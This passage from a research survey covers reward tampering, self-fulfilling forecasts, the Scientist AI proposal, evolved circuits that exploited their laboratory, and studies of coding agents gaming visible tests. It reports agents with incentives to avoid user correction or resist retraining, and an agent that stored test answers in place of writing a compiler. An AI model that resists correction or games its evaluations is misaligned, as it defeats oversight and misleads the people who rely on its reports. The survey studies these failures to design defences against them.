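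One remedy is to score future states with the agent's current reward function, as the realistic and ignorant agents did with their utility functions. This removes the direct path from the decision through the reward function to the reward. Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

Changing the reward function may still affect the agent's score indirectly. At the next step, the agent will plan by whatever reward function it then has, so changing the function changes its later actions, and these affect the states that the present function scores. Whether this gives the agent an incentive to influence the function depends on how it predicts its own later actions. A realistic agent, which predicts that it will follow the changed function, will keep away from the user and gather rocks, because a correction would make it stop gathering them. An ignorant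 agent, which plans as if its present function would always guide it, has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the numbers, so the user corrects it along the way and it gathers diamonds. Designers who mostly fear accidental damage to the reward function might prefer the realistic agent, because it protects the function, while those who expect to revise the function would prefer the ignorant one.

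These results rest on several assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it, for example, to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward at each step must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force by then. For the agent that allows for changes, the reward function must carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

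Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown function, the one the user intends. If this agent knows that the corrections are trustworthy, it goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. It can't change what the user intends, but it has an incentive to learn more about it. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

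### False inputs to the reward function

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still give it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. The agent's decision now affects the reward through the camera image, and scoring by the current reward function does not remove this path.

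An agent rewarded for the diamonds its camera shows could gain reward by sticking pictures of diamonds on the lens. Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest image. Training a world model to predict future images encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds, because the pictures may later come off the lens. If the reward depends on what the model represents about the real diamonds, sticking more pictures on the lens earns nothing. Giving the evaluator access to the world model therefore removes an incentive to tamper.

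The remedy works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going, and if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. One world model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained one stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may therefore have an incentive to protect its world model from retraining. An agent that plans as if its world model would stay the same has no such incentive, provided that the reward function is fixed and the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

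### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system that only makes forecasts can also influence its score, because people act on forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

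Ordinary machine learning judges a model by its average error on data from a fixed source. Here the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use it. They define the model's performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the model's error on that case. A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this model brings about. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it brings about itself.

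A small invented case shows how far apart these can be. A forecaster publishes a probability q for some event, and the event then happens with probability p = 0.2 + 0.6q. The score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.20 + 0.20q − 0.20q²

Suppose the forecaster first publishes 0.9. The event then happens 74% of the time. If engineers retrain the forecaster on these outcomes and ignore its influence, it publishes 0.74, and the event happens 64.4% of the time. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. The forecast settles there because publishing 0.5 makes the probability exactly 0.5. The average error of this stable forecast is 0.25.

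An optimiser that models its own influence minimises the whole formula, so it publishes either 0 or 1 and its average error is 0.20.

| Forecast, q | Probability of the event, p | Uncertainty of the event, p(1 − p) | Inaccuracy of the forecast, (p − q)² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but every other forecast scores better. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 20 percentage points, but they make the event easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Both optimisers use the same score and differ only in whether the influence on p is part of what they optimise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 also score equally well, although people may care a great deal whether the event has a 20% or an 80% chance of happening.

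An optimiser gains from modelling its influence only if that influence is fairly strong. If the strength is s instead of 0.6, and the stable forecast stays at 0.5, the average error is 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(q − 0.5)². When s is below 0.5, the forecast of 0.5 is also optimal, so an optimiser that models its influence publishes the same number as one that ignores it. When s is above 0.5, the most extreme forecasts have the lowest average error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example in which, for a range of strengths, retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

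Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data change little when the model changes a little, and if the error function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough. Under these conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they bring about. Stable and optimal forecasts both fit that description, so it doesn't determine which one a developer should want. Somebody who wants to know how likely the event is should prefer the forecast of 0.5.

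Checking accuracy will not always reveal the influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An accuracy check would expose the forecast of 0 in the example, because the event happens a fifth of the time, but a forecast that fulfils itself completely would pass.

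A forecaster can arrive at 0 or 1 in the same two ways that the solver arrived at program 3. It may have a world model that covers its readers and use that model to calculate which forecast will have the lowest error. This calculation is correct, unlike the reasoning that leads the system in Byrnes's example to answer "hematite". Or an outer loop may release many forecasters, measure their errors and keep the best, without any of them modelling their readers. Krueger and colleagues have studied this second way in experiments.

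### Leaving a path out of the objective

Designers who can't stop an optimiser from influencing part of the world may still be able to give it an objective that doesn't reward effects through that part. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. Their agent maximises only those of its effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate these, designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, and compute the reward as if it had developed that way.

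In their simplest example, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path, which earns 1, or a short path, which earns 10. A person is blocking the short path, but the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent does this and earns 10. If the designers instead treat the person's position as delicate and compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path.

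The agent can still see where the person is, and if the person has already fallen into the river, it takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The method removes only what the agent could gain by influencing the delicate part, and doesn't change the agent's read access.

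The reward function can itself be delicate, because once it is changed it may no longer penalise the change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat scoring by the current reward function as a special case of their method. The isolated model in the worked example, which predicts running times as if the computer had gained no hardware, is another special case.

In the forecasting case, the choice of default affects whether the forecast is accurate. Suppose designers fix the event's probability at the value that a default forecast would produce. With a default of 0.5, that value is 0.5, so the best forecast is also 0.5. With a default of 0, the value is 0.2, so the best forecast is 0.2, but publishing it raises the real probability to 0.32. The optimiser has no incentive to influence the event in either case, but its forecast is accurate only if the designers choose the default well or repeat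 the calculation until the forecast stops changing.

An agent with no incentive to influence something may still damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Three ways of estimating the default all slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that undirected influence rarely harms it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They think stability would be hard to prove.

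Designers also need a correct causal graph, a way to observe the delicate part, and a defensible decision about what counts as delicate. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine how much of an effect travels along the permitted paths. Designers must then make further assumptions or rely on a simulation, which may not match the machine, as in the worked example.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

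*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that a capable agent trained to maximise reward might learn that its reward is a number in a computer's memory. Its best policy would then be to seize that memory and stop people from taking it back. The paper compares such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish, then grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hands. This argument applies to an agent that maximises the reward it receives, but not to one that scores plans by its current reward function.

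Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions with full use of those theories. For safety, the design relies on giving the system no goals and no means to act. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch, so a company couldn't get this design just by separating the parts of an existing language model.

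In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, which is an initial assignment of probabilities. The consequences of the system's predictions must not reward it, penalise it or determine which version of it survives. Developers may add the results of earlier predictions to a later dataset, but only as ordinary observations for a new training run.

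The dataset also separates facts from claims. For most texts, it records who wrote a statement, and the predictor estimates separately whether the statement is true. This is meant to let the predictor learn from what people write without imitating their goals. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting texts into this form must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm.

Such a predictor's world model can still include its own influence, even though that influence is not part of what training optimises. In the forecasting case, somebody could query the predictor for the event's probability if the system published 0.3, and an accurate predictor would output 0.38. Ordinary code outside the predictor could repeat the query with other forecasts until the published forecast and the resulting probability matched, which happens at 0.5.

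Sometimes several conflicting forecasts would each be accurate if issued. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank is safe, they leave their money there and the bank survives. If they believe a forecast that it will fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the outside code, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. In this example, that choice still amounts to deciding whether the bank survives.

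The outside code also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system answered than if it gave no answer. If the increase is above a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

### Could training still produce a dangerous predictor?

A network may develop an internal optimiser that its training never called for, as Hubinger and colleagues warned. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound, which holds at every step of training:

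probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when possible predictors are grouped by training error and weighted by how likely each is at the network's random starting point. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion predictors in every group were dangerous, and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, since the paper does not estimate R or C for a real network.

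The argument for a small R is that a serious harm would require many false reassurances to the guardrail, all consistent with one another, and random errors would almost never be that consistent. The paper excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. But all of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one faulty mechanism could produce many coordinated errors. Counting combinations of answers might therefore make dangerous predictors seem rarer than they are. The argument for a small C is that the training carries no direct signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. That is a reason to expect a smaller C than with training on real-world rewards, but how small has to be measured.

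Another objection is that a predictor's answers may not reflect what its network has learned. Bengio and colleagues' design requires the system to state the claims behind its reasoning in ordinary language and give each a probability, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. They accept that some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words, in which case this check would miss it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used to filter prompts for a more powerful agent couldn't reliably block every harmful one. The 2026 proof doesn't answer this objection because it doesn't cover hostile prompts.

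The rule against feedback has to apply to the company as well as the training program. Suppose a firm trains ten predictors by the rules, releases them all and keeps the one with the lowest error. In the forecasting case, this selection favours predictors that publish numbers near 0 or 1, even though no single training run used the consequences. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection too, but a firm that competes on measured accuracy would have a reason to do it anyway. Gwern similarly expects firms to give up tools for agents.

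LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

### Whether a trained network follows the diagram

A causal influence diagram describes the objective that designers set. Everitt and colleagues say their analysis covers only this objective, not whether a trained network ends up pursuing it. The result for path-specific objectives likewise concerns agents that are optimal for the objective. A real network may be far from optimal, or may have learned some other rule that earned the same score during training.

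The forecasting case shows how training can leave the question open. Suppose engineers train a network on past events, which its forecasts can't affect. One possible network reports the probability it calculates. Another works out which forecast will have the lowest error, taking into account any influence the forecast has on the outcome. Because the forecasts can't change p during training, both networks publish q = p and have identical training errors. The diagram of their training correctly shows no path from forecast to outcome. But once people begin to act on the forecasts, the first network can go on reporting accurate probabilities, while the second publishes 0 or 1.

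Engineers could test for the difference by letting a network's forecasts influence a harmless simulated event, then comparing the forecasts with how often the event happens. The influence would have to be strong enough, because the two networks would still agree if s were below 0.5. The test would also miss a network that recognised the simulation and behaved differently in it.

The diagram can also be wrong about the machine. If the delivery program can write to its step counter's memory, but an engineer leaves out the arrow from the program to that memory, the diagram rules out an incentive that exists.

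## Experiments on searches that exploited their surroundings

An engineer can leave a path out of a system diagram because nobody yet knows it exists. Researchers found such paths in the 1990s, when they began to evolve electronic circuits on real chips. The searches had no world model and the circuits were tiny, but some relied on parts of the laboratory that nobody had meant them to use.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

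In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that tells two tones apart. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that a computer wires together by loading a string of bits. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The input was a square wave of 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

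Distinguishing the periods would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. The periods were roughly 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to respond, and many people thought the task impossible.

The proposer began with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation it kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random. The evaluator loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was

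|k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| ÷ 10

where S₁ is the sum of the readings for the 1 kHz tone and S₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference mattered. When they were equal, a circuit that merely connected the input to the output gained a little from irregularities in the measurement, and the search couldn't get past it. Thompson also had to reward partial success. His earlier attempts checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed.

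The run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials of five seconds each, and took two to three weeks. The output of the best final circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output, yet it did worse when Thompson held those cells at a constant value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip was designed for digital logic, but there was no clock to make the cells wait until their neighbours had settled at 0 or 1, so the search could use them as analogue parts.

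The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he moved the design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

This circuit did the task it was scored on, so it did not cheat. It shows that a blind search can find physical effects that appear in no description of the candidates, when those effects improve the measured score. But those effects were inside the chip. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design tied to one chip would score badly.

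### The evolved radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) report a search that used something outside its circuit. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate, in this case 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

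Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary trials Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise. For a frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (fₘᵢₙ ÷ fₘₐₓ) × (F − |F − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, F is the target and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency, over 20 readings in two milliseconds, rewards a steady signal. Below 60 Hz the score was just a, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as an oscillation.

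Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily when the researchers checked them with an oscilloscope. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not against these radio signals.

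Laboratory equipment affected other circuits as well. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as an electrical path to 0 volts, which made the measuring instrument part of the candidate, and they stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains, though one worked again after the computer reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off.

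In the exchange under Skalse's post, one side held that a program could use its hardware as sense organs and work out a model of the world. The evolved radio supports the first half of that claim, since the search produced a sensor that nobody had designed. Bird and Layzell say this requires that the device is in the physical world, that its parts have no fixed roles, and that those parts respond to many kinds of influence. An ordinary program meets the last two conditions much less well, because it can't rewire its processor and engineers design digital chips to ignore small voltage changes. The radio doesn't support the second half of the claim, because the circuit had no model of anything and amplified a signal that happened to score well.

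The radio program in that exchange sent a message, which would save no time until several later steps had also succeeded. The evolved circuit only received, so it could be useful as soon as there was a signal to pick up. Because Layzell rewarded strong output of any kind, the search could also reach the radio in stages, first finding an amplifier and then a steady signal to amplify.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance how a circuit can interact with its environment. Scoring candidates on a model of an isolated machine is attractive for this reason, but it can also reject designs that work. In their experiment, the genuine oscillators failed to oscillate in simulation, even with all the stray capacitance that researchers expected in the real circuit, so a search that relied on this simulator would have discarded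 them.

Research of this kind slowed after the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and others stopped publishing what the configuration bits meant. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it on a modern chip whose configuration format other people had worked out. The same hand-made oscillator ran at a different frequency on each of four chips of one model, from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, so a search could still exploit differences between nominally identical chips.

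They also evolved an oscillator, and scored each circuit by how close its pulse count in one second came to a target. Within 100 generations, the best circuit reached the maximum score by producing the right count once. Its output turned out to stay high and dip at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 pulses a second. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents an evolved tone discriminator, so Thompson's task is also possible on newer hardware.

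### Short-sighted learners

The radio circuit used a signal from its surroundings but did not have to alter them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners that could raise their scores by changing their own future inputs. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, and *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Whether an incentive stays hidden depends on the learning algorithm.

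The usual way to hide such incentives is to make the learner short-sighted, so that it improves only its score at the current step. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens when an outer loop is added around such a learner. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies weights as well as settings, many times in one run, it has more control over the result than most searches over settings do.

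One test is a prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers that are each zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for one number, the other loses its randomness and will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now, so a learner that minimises only its present error should never do it.

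The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The names are a little confusing because the short-sighted learner is supposed to defect. If it cooperates, it gives up reward now to increase its own future reward, which its designers meant it to ignore.

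### What the outer loop changed

The ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed under population-based training with a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more failures with larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and frequent copying gives the outer loop more chances to spread it.

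Everything else stayed the same, including the short-sighted inner learner and the measure of success. In the game, the learner's whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't represent or plan for the future. The outer loop had no model of the game either. It compared scores, some of which were higher because of what the learner had done earlier.

Krueger and colleagues think that a correlation between a learner's past and present actions is responsible for the failures. Learners mostly repeat themselves, so one that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is now receiving the benefit. If the outer loop compares learners at a single step, a habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so it copies the cooperator. Another possible explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learner, but this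 can't account for the failures that occurred when copying took place after every step.

They checked the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than one. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. This learner keeps a table of the average reward for each action, like the tabular learner in Skalse's maze. If both previous actions were equally common, the table would show 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But because the learner usually repeats its last action, it mostly records −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

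In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner went on cooperating most of the time, and this continued in much longer runs. The researchers had given the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and began each run as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that a short-sighted rule can fail by itself, but it is weak evidence about how often one would.

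### News recommendations

The same researchers built a simple model of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the user will click and puts one at the top. The user then becomes more interested in that article's topic. Users of a given type also become more likely to return if they like the top article. The recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

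Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because the model makes users' interests follow recommendations whatever the recommender does. It is better to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than those trained without it, and below 60% they had changed them less. This pattern also depended on how the researchers set up the model. It held when user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change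 faster than their interests.

These results are relevant to the firm that releases ten predictors and keeps the one with the lowest error, because it is running an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues show that such selection can work in practice, at least when a useful influence is one step away and every learner can find it by chance. They don't show that it would find a plan with many steps.

### Moving learners between environments

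The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, in which N learners share N copies of the environment and each learner moves to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next step for the learner that arrives after it. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an environment in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative play.

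Moving recommenders between copies of the news service did not work. Combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how much the users changed, and without population-based training it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different over time. Once one copy has mostly sports readers and another mostly political ones, a recommender that moves between them faces a different task each time.

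Real services would have this problem and others. Context swapping needs several copies of the environment that don't influence one another, but a company has only one stock market or electorate to forecast. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives need a causal model of the users instead of copies.

### Language models that write faster code

The proposers described so far made random changes or copied whatever had scored well. Language models, by contrast, start with a good deal of knowledge about processors, compilers and how programmers write tests. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the company Weco AI reprint their earlier study, which measured how often such a model raises the visible score without doing better at the task that score is meant to measure.

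For 100 steps, their agent edits a program, runs the visible evaluation, and uses a tree search to choose which version to develop next. The researchers then score the result on a more realistic evaluation that the agent never sees. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, and ran each model three times on every task.

The researchers took 43 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark and ten from another benchmark, ALE-Bench. The KernelBench tasks involve speeding up a kernel, a small program that does one operation of a neural network on a graphics chip. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was how fast complete models trained when they used the kernel. The ALE-Bench tasks are problems in scheduling, packing and similar subjects. Their visible score covered a limited set of test cases, and their hidden score covered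 the full set.

A result counted as *reward hacking*, or gaming a score, when the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. The problem got worse with more search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

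Some of these gains came from exploiting the evaluation. A single edit can make a kernel fast only under the conditions of the test, or leave out work that real training needs. But the definition also includes honest work that made no difference. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time and the agent doubles its speed. Training becomes about 1% faster, a gain that a small delay elsewhere or noise in the timing could cancel. The study would count this as reward hacking, although the agent exploited nothing. On ALE-Bench, a program that does well on the visible cases and badly on the rest may simply have been fitted too closely to a small sample. The figures are good evidence that the visible scores were misleading, but much weaker evidence of how often a model exploited a flaw.

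The researchers also asked the model to review its own work for signs of gaming. On KernelBench, reviewing after each improvement in the visible score reduced the rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. When each step had a 15% chance of being followed by a review, the rate was 61.5%, but with chances of 10% and 20% it was slightly higher than with no review. On ALE-Bench, reviewing after each improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% don't, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

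### Larger programs

SpecBench itself deals with whole programs instead of speed. It has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The measure is

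gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The held-out tests are meant to require nothing beyond the specification, and for every task there is a program that passes both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran several coding agents about 2,000 times in all. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, but they differed widely on the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out scores was smaller for stronger models, but above zero for every model. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks went badly and some long ones went well.

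In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the lookup program over the real compiler because it compared only their scores on the visible tests.

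Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for separate features, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is poor engineering, but a programmer whose only feedback was a list of separate checks might do no better. The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, independently of SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used to develop it had included only valid ones.

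Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. For the database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop represents about three tests. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. A more complete test helps if the agent can do the work and only lacked a reason to, but it can't give the agent an ability it lacks.

### What each search could touch

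| Experiment | Proposer | Evaluator | What candidates could affect | What raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Random changes to strings of bits | Voltage from a real chip | The chip | Physical effects between cells |
| Bird and Layzell | Random changes to the switches | Strength and frequency over two milliseconds | The circuit board | Radio signals from nearby computers |
| Krueger and colleagues | Copying, with random changes to settings | Reward, error or accuracy | A simulated environment | Changes to the learner's own later inputs |
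| Zhao and colleagues | Language model | Speed alone, or visible tests | The program it was writing | Differences between the tests and real use |

A candidate exploits a weak test when it scores well without doing the job, as the fake compiler did. It can do this without changing anything outside itself. A candidate that reaches outside its problem, like program 3 in the worked example, does the job and gains by altering something that its designers took as fixed. The code experiments show many weak tests. Candidates raised their scores by changing their surroundings only in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where the surroundings were a few lines of simulation, written so that one action was enough. The radio circuit falls between the two, because it used an outside signal to exploit a weak test but did not change the signal.

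The agents in the code experiments also had little reason to look further. A program can't pass more than 100% of the visible tests, so once an agent has got there by ordinary means or by storing the answers, extra hardware would add nothing to its score. The kernel tasks are different because speed has no such ceiling, and extra hardware from any source would improve the measured time. But the exploits that Zhao and colleagues describe are changes to the submitted code, which are probably much easier to find than a way of getting another processor.

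Held-out tests would not expose program 3. It gives right answers, and on a connected machine it would finish early on both the hidden and the visible problems, so its two scores would be nearly the same. Thompson's check, in which he moved the circuit and measured it again, is better suited to this. The equivalent here would be to run program 3 on a sealed machine, where it would lose its advantage.

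## Self-improving agents and which of their parts can be changed

Unlike the coding agents in SpecBench, which wrote programs for other people to use, a self-improving agent edits its own software. It usually does this through an outer loop like the one Shah and Kathrotia describe, in which a proposer edits the harness, an evaluator tests the new version and a selection rule determines whether the system keeps it. The language model's weights stay frozen, so any gain comes from the harness.

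*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a fairly simple system of this kind. It starts with a short prompt and basic tools for editing files and running commands. In each round, the agent attempts some tasks, and separate software groups its failures by cause. The same model then reads a summary of those groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. In one task, for example, a model called MiniMax M2.5 explored a dataset for so long that it never wrote the answer file. One edit added an instruction to write a first version of the required file as early as possible. Another made the system tell the model, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating itself.

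An edit survives only if the new harness passes at least as many tasks as before on each of two sets, and more on at least one of them. The proposer receives information about failures on one set and has no access to the other. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The smallest gain was from 52.0% to 55.5%, on repairing software, and the largest was from 44.4% to 85.0%, on tasks that involve several apps. But the hidden set isn't an independent test of the final harness, because the acceptance rule uses it in every round to reject any edit that lowers the score on it.

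### Three design choices

Shah and Kathrotia describe three choices in designing such a system. One is which model proposes the edits. In Self-Harness, the model that does the tasks also proposes the changes. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead used a strong coding agent to write harnesses for other models. Shah and Kathrotia recommend an outside proposer when the task model is small or specialised. They also cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed edits about as useful as those of the best models, presumably because diagnosing a failure from its records is easier than doing the task.

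Designers also choose whether the proposer can edit only the harness that does the tasks or also the program that writes the edits. Shah and Kathrotia ran experiments on the related question of how much of the task harness to open to edits at once. They started with a 142-line harness for fixing bugs in Python projects and kept the task model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, frozen.

| Harness | Bugs fixed, out of 40 | Tokens per bug attempted |
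|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 114,800 |
| All four modules rewritten at once, with no token limit | 17 | 451,600 |
| One module changed at a time, with checks and a token limit | 16 | 46,700 |

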